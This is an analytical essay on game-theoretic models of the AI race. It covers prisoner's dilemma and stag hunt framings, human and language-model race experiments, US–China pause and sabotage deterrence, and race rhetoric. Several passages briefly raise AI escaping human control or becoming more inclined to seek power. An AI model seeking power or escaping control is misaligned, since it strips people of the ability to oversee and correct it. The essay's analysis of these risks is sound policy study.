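With half that head start, the leader has to use about 3.5 times as much AI to deter the laggard. More AI deters the laggard because it makes both teams richer, and so less willing to risk catastrophe for extra consumption. The risk of catastrophe rises from 33% to 75%. Even 33% is high, and it reflects a model that values growth so highly that a planner acting for society would accept a one in three risk for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

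People who fall behind seem to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

A big lead can also make cooperation harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the pacing equilibrium requires the leader to wait for the laggard to catch up, and a leader that is far enough ahead would rather race. It might accept a pause that preserved its lead, but the laggard would then have less reason to agree.

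### Chinese and open-weight developers

The leading American companies could be in a stag hunt with one another and a prisoner's dilemma with developers further behind. If three leaders could pause without the rest, and p* were 0.5, each would have to be about 71% sure that each of the other two would pause, compared with 84% for each of four rivals. Proposals for the leaders to pause together depend on the developers behind them staying behind long enough for the pause to be useful.

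American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, yet the best Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are only months behind the leaders. Chinese developers may be using their chips unusually well, or they may be learning a lot from American models and research. If they mostly rely on their own research, they could catch up within months of the leaders pausing, but a pause would slow them down too if they mostly learn from the leaders.

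*Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's. Suppose each source provides half of its progress. If the leaders stopped and the follower continued its own research at a steady pace, it would need a year rather than six months to reach the point where they stopped. Going further might be slower still, because it would have nobody ahead to learn from and fewer chips to experiment with.

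This gives the leaders some room for a short pause, but how much is uncertain. It would help to know whether open-weight developers slow down when the leading companies keep their best systems private. The follower in that model can also cause a catastrophe on its own once it reaches dangerous capabilities, so too long a pause could just change which developer causes it.

Open-weight developers also complicate a pause because they can't recall the weights they have already released. Even if they stop working on new models, anyone with enough chips can continue training from those weights. Each release therefore adds possible competitors, including some who were never invited to join the agreement. A pause that includes an open-weight developer may also have to cover the large suppliers of computing power that others would need to build on its models.

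Giving models away reduces the profit from winning, so an open-weight developer may have less commercial reason to race past a pause. It could still race for prestige, for its country or to sell other services. Its openness also wouldn't calm the leaders the way full publication by every lab does in Gan's model. If only the laggards publish, the leaders keep their secrets and keep competing with each other, while every developer behind them gets closer.

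## Experiments with people and AI models playing the race

In the models so far, each developer works out its best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assumed instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. Two experiments published in 2026, one with people and one with language models, used the rules of their model. The researchers set the payoffs in both experiments, so the results can show how players behave in a particular game but not which game real developers are in.

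### Developers that imitate success

In the model, 100 simulated teams meet in pairs and race to finish a fixed number of rounds of work. A safe team pays a little for precautions in each round. An unsafe team skips them and works s times as fast, but with probability d it has a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Teams tend to switch to whichever strategy is earning more.

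In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income from each round. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a team that finishes sooner earns more. If the prize divided by the number of rounds counts as 1, the four payoffs are roughly

- R = 1/2
- T = s(1 − d)
- P = s(1 − d)/2
- S = 0

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the game depends on the setback risk as follows:

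| Setback risk d | Game | Behavior that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the "dilemma zone", because teams there would do better if all were safe but learn to be unsafe. In the top part of the zone, safety would be self-enforcing once every team had adopted it, but racing still spreads because it is risk dominant. In the model, there is a reason to force teams to be safe only in this zone, because below it they earn more by taking the risk and above it they learn to be safe without help.

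If cutting corners doubles a team's speed, the zone runs from a 50% risk to an 83% risk. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the upper limit rises until safety no longer spreads on its own at any level of risk. This happens because a safe team in a larger race is more likely to face at least one unsafe rival, which then wins the prize.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and teams can end up too cautious. Suppose inspectors catch an unsafe team half the time, and a team that is caught earns nothing that round. The paper's costs and benefits then favour safety however likely a setback is, yet two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones if the risk is below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they measure social welfare by the teams' own earnings, so this advice wouldn't apply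 to accidents that hurt the public.

### People racing for £2

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos turned the model into an online game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

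In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had developed unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

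Players also earned a few points in each round, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. These payoffs alone form a deadlock, but the prize and the setback change the game. If each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and d is the maximum risk, the expected totals over nine rounds are:

- R = 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- T = (1 − d)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − d)
- P = (1 − d)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − d)
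- S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once d passes about 13%. Up to that point the whole race is a deadlock. From there to about 51% it is a prisoner's dilemma, then a stag hunt up to 92%, and harmony beyond that. So none of the three groups was playing a prisoner's dilemma:

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | p* | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
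| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | none | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 0.03 | 56% |

The last column leaves out the first round. In the 90% group, a player needed to see only a 3% chance that their rival would play safe to prefer playing safe throughout. Yet people in that group chose unsafe just as often as people in the 60% group. A winner who chose unsafe at the average rate had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

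That isn't necessarily foolish, because players could change course in every round. If both players choose safe throughout a nine-round race, except that one chooses unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Their setback risk is only 10%, even in the 90% group, and they can expect about 99 points instead of 59. The stag hunt in the table therefore exists only if players treat the race as a single decision. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the option of a small cut in safety also removed the stag hunt.

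A player could also expect more points from losing the race than from winning it. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and loses. In the 90% group, the copier would expect about 17 points and the winner about 12, because only the winner can have a setback.

The difference between the 10% group and the others was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. They had added the 10% group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

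### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers planned to test whether the 60% and 90% groups behaved differently and whether people who liked to gamble acted unsafely more often. They found no sign of either, and looked at the effect of race position only afterwards.

When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for players' first moves. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. These results don't justify concluding that a lagging AI company will cut corners.

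The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The paper compares this to *tit for tat*, a strategy of copying the other player's last move that is common in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit for tat is milder than the trigger strategy, since a player who copies will return to safety if the rival does. But this analysis was also unplanned, and it can't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

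### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Han and Fernández Domingos, gave seven language models the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so cautious models never played against reckless ones. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

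For five of the models, the paper also breaks down the choices over the whole race by maximum risk:

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. So it raced when the whole race was a deadlock and held back when the race was a stag hunt. The experiment can't show that it reasoned in those terms.

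The evolutionary model predicts people's choices poorly. With a standard setting for how strongly players imitate those who do better, it predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups. It came close to people's choices only when the researchers made imitation respond very weakly to payoffs, which amounts to assuming a lot of noise.

People also differed more from one another than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the opening five rounds into 11 common patterns of play. All 11 occurred among people, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. GPT-5.4 nano shows why averages can mislead. Its overall rate was almost the same as people's, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, barely predicted the model's.

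Instructions could change the models' behavior drastically. When the researchers told a model that its company was run by someone with a large appetite for risk rather than a very small one, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for gambling, measured before the race, had almost no connection with how they played. A language model's choices here may therefore reflect its instructions more than any settled attitude to risk.

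It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The stronger models may well do better, but a player can make legal moves without keeping track of the race.

Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. However, each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

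### Telling a dilemma from a stag hunt

The race game mixes several kinds of incentive, so it is a poor test of whether players treat a prisoner's dilemma differently from a stag hunt. Cobben and colleagues tested this more directly by having 15 language models make one choice in each scenario the researchers had written. On average, the models cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts.

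The averages conceal very different habits:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash largely followed game theory, defecting where defection is dominant and usually cooperating where cooperation is self-sustaining. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated even when it would have gained by defecting. In one scenario, a defense minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Given the same description of the payoffs, Claude accepted the limits and Grok chose to speed up deployment.

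Five of the 15 models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the reverse of what the payoffs favor. They may have been responding to the wording of the choice, or they may have given weight to the other side's payoff as well as their own. In the second case, they were in effect playing a different game from the one in the scenario. The same problem arises with people, because an experimenter controls what players earn but not everything they value.

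### From players to companies

Players in the human experiment had two minutes for each choice and a prize of £2, whereas a company can take months and consult experts, and its survival may be at stake. Higher stakes might make players think harder about the rules, but no experimenter can impose a loss as bad as a global catastrophe.

The experiment also sets fixed values for the things that people disagree about in the case of AI. An outright winner who avoids a setback gets roughly 110 to 120 points, while a loser usually gets less than 20. This corresponds to an enmity of about 0.9 in the illustrative model, and companies that cared much less about losing might behave quite differently from these players.

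A setback hurt only the player who had it, which may make holding back more attractive than it would be in a race where one accident ruins everyone. Players saw each other's moves after every round, whereas developers can hide their progress for months. Players also knew the maximum risk from the start, and it never changed. Neither the human experiment nor its counterpart with language models tests what happens when players receive a warning mid-race, or when only one of them believes it.

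The tendency to match a rival is the result most likely to carry over to companies, because it also appears in experiments with other rules. If company leaders behave the same way, a visible breach could quickly undo a pause. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, but this result is harder to apply. It might mean that a more alarming warning changes little, or only that these players found the risk formula hard to use.

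Exercises with expert players are more realistic, but organisers have less control over what the players want. According to Girven, RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, covering nine AI crises and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as senior American officials and recommended a response to a crisis. Because the players were all advising the same government, those sessions can't show whether rivals would hold back for each other.

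Intelligence Rising, another exercise, does have rival teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Even experienced players can evidently escalate quickly, but one session can't show how often they do. The moderator decided the ban's consequences, so whether restraint benefits a team in such an exercise depends partly on the moderator's own view of the race.

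## Whether the game between governments is the same

A government can order every company on its territory to stop, so a pause might depend on just two decisions, by the US and Chinese governments. Researchers who have modeled these decisions disagree about whether they form a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, above all about what each government thinks would happen if both countries held back.

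### Two RAND models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that can each develop AI carefully or accelerate by giving less priority to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets F and the other gets L. If only one accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. A country's expected payoffs are:

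| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | (F + L)/2 | xF + (1 − x)L − c |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − x)F + xL − c | (F + L)/2 − c |

Accelerating past a careful rival pays when

(1/2 − x)(F − L) > c.

The left side is the value of a head start. If it exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, it is a stag hunt. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country beats an accelerating one a quarter of the time. The head start is then worth 2:

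| Shared cost c | R | T | P | S | Game | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt | 0.67 |

In the stag hunt, the trust threshold is the value of the head start divided by c. So the model supports the report's title only if c is small, but Abraham and colleagues don't estimate it. They expect countries to keep accelerating until both sides recognise the danger and have some way to coordinate.

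In this model, both countries incur c even if the careful one wins, so a country whose rival accelerates cannot avoid c by being careful. If c applied only when the winner had accelerated, the example would be a stag hunt for values of c between about 2.7 and 8, and a harmony game above 8.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose these earnings don't depend on what the countries do, and that each country will accelerate for good if the other ever does. A country that breaks the agreement gets a one-round head start, which is worth 2 if AGI arrives in that round and nothing otherwise. But both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, so the country that broke the agreement is certain to lose c. If c is 1, the agreement can hold when the chance of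 AGI in each round is below 50%, although a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

This suggests that an agreement is easier to keep while AGI is far off. If the chance of reaching AGI in each round rose over time, an agreement that was stable at 10% would break down at 60%, and countries that foresaw this might break it earlier.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each makes the competition worse. Repeated play usually helps cooperation, as it does for Abraham and colleagues, but it can't if one round leaves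 the loser unable to retaliate. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible once Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind most calls to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. It argues that if these assumptions are true, the dangers of a race outweigh the benefits of winning it.

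The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed state that expected a rival's superintelligence to disable its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack and think none of them works. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. It might keep the project secret, but enormous data centers are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

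The second danger is losing control of the AI. To overwhelm every other military before anyone could respond, an AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies. This makes an American victory less attractive to Americans who want to protect democracy, but it might make victory more attractive to the few people who would hold the power, some of whom might be making the decision.

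Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting "trust dilemma" with R at 10, T at 2, P at 1 and S at 0. With these numbers, each state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that the other will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because the trust a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This isn't quite right, because the trust needed also depends on T. If T rises from 2 to 9, that gap is unchanged, but the threshold rises to 50%.

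In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. This is still a stag hunt, because the United States would stop if it were certain that China would too, but it will build unless it is more than 90% sure.

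Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, and change it in three steps:

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
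| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They lower P because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and solving the technical problem of controlling AI would prevent only some of them. Laws and diplomacy take time that a race doesn't allow. Much safety research is also useless unless developers can stop when it reveals a problem.

T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, could be lower because a small lead may not bring domination. A state might need to be many steps ahead of its rival, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control.

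Finally, they raise R because states that cooperate can not only avoid a race but also work together on safety techniques, verification and preventing misuse. This step produces the stag hunt, so the result depends on an active partnership. If two states stopped and did nothing else, R would presumably stay at 3 and the game would remain on the border.

Their first step lowers only P, so it doesn't change which game it is. But a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If they had lowered T to account for this, they would have reached a stag hunt without counting the benefits of cooperation. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

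### When one country is ahead

The United States and China may not be evenly matched. The model by Roussel and colleagues includes a capability gap, and its effect is easiest to see through q, the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice. A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C > (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−b)) × q − 1,

and it should pause even if its rival races if

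C > (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(b) − 1) × q − 1.

As before, C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be, and W is what a state loses by coming second. The safety level of a racing state is s, and b is 1 − s divided by the uncertainty about the technology. With W at 1, s at 0.85 and uncertainty at 0.1, the two thresholds are 5.2q − 1 and 19.7q − 1. The stable outcomes are then:

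| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Stag hunt | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | C below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning would rather pause than take even a modest risk of catastrophe. The laggard may see the pause as its only opportunity to overtake, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Trust doesn't help here, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause.

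An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is, because both sides can get the technology at about the same time. Roussel and colleagues think the temptation to race is strongest between near-equals. Their formulas are consistent with both views. Evenly matched states can sustain a truce at a lower C than unequal ones, but can also stay stuck in a race at a much higher C. It is also unclear which row describes the United States and China, because the gap in their computing power is much larger than the gap between their best models.

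### Where the two sides disagree

The most important difference between the RAND report and *The Manhattan Trap* is what they mean by mutual restraint. In the RAND report, Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will build AGI even if both are careful, so each still has an even chance of coming second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence and both states survive.

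Take a state that considers defeat as bad as disaster and puts the risk of losing control at 20%. Whether it would race past a stopped rival depends on the assumptions in this table, where each of the last two rows adds to the row above it:

| Assumption | R | T | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause only delays the contest | 0.5 | 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 1 | 0.8 | Stag hunt |
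| Winning is worth 1.5 instead of 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A lone racer faces a 30% chance of a ruinous attack | 1 | 0.84 | Stag hunt |

The third row is about the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above all, so a safe victory is no better than the survival they already have. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would value that victory more. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes rising American and Chinese investment in AI to the technology's potential to amplify a state's power. A state could want that power for defensive or aggressive reasons, and we can't tell which from its investment alone.

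A higher chance of losing control would also restore the stag hunt. If winning is worth 1.5, racing while the other side holds back stops being attractive once the risk passes 33%. Two governments that agree on everything else could still be playing different games if one puts this risk at 20% and the other at 40%.

The chance of an attack is probably the hardest of these to estimate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which states that were behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players in a war game don't suffer the consequences of a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a less direct route, in which an AI race makes a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. In the table, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint if the chance of an attack is above one in six.

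Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster AGI development could increase strategic stability. If the gain were large enough, P would exceed R, and neither country would have reason to want a pause.

By late 2026, more writers were arguing for restraint. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint on frontier AI "the rational choice for each state", which on its own could describe either harmony or a stag hunt. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, is about constraints on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit. States in a harmony game would have little need for these, because they would stop anyway. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) says more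 explicitly that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which could provide that confidence even if neither side trusts the other's intentions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also try to make racing alone less attractive by threatening to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the three expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and to stop the rival with cyberattacks on data centers or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

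In the illustrative model, with an accident risk of 10% and an enmity of 0.5, R is 0.75, T is 0.90, P is 0.675 and S is 0.45, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that has paused can sabotage a rival that hasn't. If the sabotage works, both states are back in a mutual pause, but the racer has lost equipment worth 0.2.

| Chance that sabotage works | T | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
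| None | 0.90 | 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.60 | Stag hunt |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.69 | Harmony |

The threat lowers T, and it raises S because a state that pauses alone is no longer helpless. But if a failed sprint did the racer no damage, T would be 0.825 in the middle row, and racing would still be worth trying.

These figures leave out the chance that sabotage starts a war. If sabotage works half the time and war would be as bad as an AI disaster, a state with this level of enmity should attack only if the chance of war is below 25%. Above that, its threat is a bluff. A state that considers defeat as bad as war would attack at almost any risk, so its threat is believable. Threats of sabotage are therefore most convincing when they come from the states most likely to start a war over AI.

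Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to further dangers. As data centers become better protected against cyberattacks, missiles may be the only threat left. A state might also strike because it wrongly believed that a building housed its rival's most advanced project. And deterrence works only if each government knows what the other will treat as aggression, which is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons because the technology keeps changing.

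They doubt that sabotage could hold AI back for long, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centers unnecessary. A standoff might also encourage states to design AIs to defeat an enemy, which could make those AIs more inclined to seek power. But a standoff would buy time for safety research and diplomacy. They don't decide whether states should pursue one.

Mutual sabotage is the bad equilibrium in Root's prisoner's dilemma, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of it creates stability. For the threat to deter racing, each state must attack only if the other races, because a state that will be sabotaged regardless gains nothing by holding back.

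Some researchers prefer to reduce the fear that would prompt an attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could show it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries, which would lower a rival's hostility if the rival believed it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

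### What governments can do that companies can't

A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, but a state may fear conquest. That fear pushes the state's enmity toward 1. In the illustrative model, where a pause only delays the contest, such a state would race even if its rival stopped, at any accident risk below 50%. Sharing the technology might change that. An article in Lawfare points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the United States and China could share their most advanced models, and neither would face the other's AI without its own. But each shared model could then cause an accident in either country.

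States could also prepare to survive a defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. If defeat were less dangerous, states would be less afraid to stop first.

Governments are better than companies at finding out what their rivals are doing because they have satellites and spies. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide from these. But the inspections that prove a state is complying with an agreement can also expose military secrets and endanger it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

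Katzke and Futerman believe superintelligence is a favourable case for a verifiable treaty. Its training would look different from most civilian AI work, and it can't yet be embedded in the economy or the armed forces because it doesn't exist. States could also keep training centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see only the training centres. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. They think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart.

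Governments are also better able to enforce a pause. A government can fine or close a company that breaks one, and it can put pressure on another state. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that the United States should be ready to use threats to get China to agree to mutual pacing. A penalty larger than T − R would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Salib also thinks China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so a pause that froze the American lead might need to give China a way to catch up.

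States may also be more patient than companies, since they expect to exist for much longer, and patience makes the threat of future retaliation more effective. But their leaders may not share that patience. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidential elections come every four years and that the party in power is trying to win the next one. A president could therefore prefer to race even when the country would be better off with a pause.

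## Whether calling it a race makes it one

An American president deciding whether to pause has to guess what China would do, and much of what Americans hear about China's plans comes from other Americans. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is a low estimate of p, the chance that a rival will hold back. If enough people on both sides believe that claim, it could become true.

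### How a prediction comes true

In the illustrative model, with an accident risk of 30% and an enmity of 0.5, each side should pause if it is at least 78% sure that the other will. Suppose the American government thinks there is an 80% chance that China will pause, so it plans to pause too. A senior Chinese official then gives a speech about winning the AI race. If a government planning to race is twice as likely to allow such a speech as one planning to pause, the American estimate should fall to 67%. That is below 78%, so the United States races, and China races in response. Both had wanted to pause, but each can now cite the other's racing as proof that its fears were justified.

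At an accident risk of 40%, the threshold is only 50%, and the same speech would not have changed the American decision. So careless talk is less likely to change a government's decision when governments agree that the danger is great.

A public speech can also do more harm than a private doubt, because each side knows that the other heard it and has to consider how the other will react. For the same reason, a joint public finding can do more good than two private briefings.

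The effect of race talk depends on why listeners think the speaker is saying it. If a company would talk about a race whatever its rival intended, because the talk helps it win contracts or avoid regulation, the talk is no evidence about the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money, arguing that OpenAI had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. An official who reached that conclusion had no reason to lower p because of what Altman said.

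Lowering p changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but if the game repeats, race talk can undermine a pause that depends on the threat of retaliation.

Talk can also change the payoffs. Vice President JD Vance described how bad losing could be when he warned that if America paused, its people could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. If that warning raised American enmity from 0.5 to 0.7 while the accident risk stayed at 30%, racing alone (0.70) would become better than a mutual pause (0.65). The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that China had stopped would no longer be enough to stop the United States. Promises of "global dominance", the phrase in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, could have a similar effect by making the prize look bigger and more exclusive.

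### The argument against the word

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to treat the race narrative as a danger separate from an actual race. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, but they thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

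Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

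Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Each country's extra spending looks aggressive to the other, which then spends more too. They also describe how a leading developer can create its own competition by showing rivals that an approach works. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

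Katja Grace objected in Time in 2023 that AI developers' incentives differ from those in a classic arms race, where one side can at least get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. This is the stag hunt between developers who each think they are the safer one.

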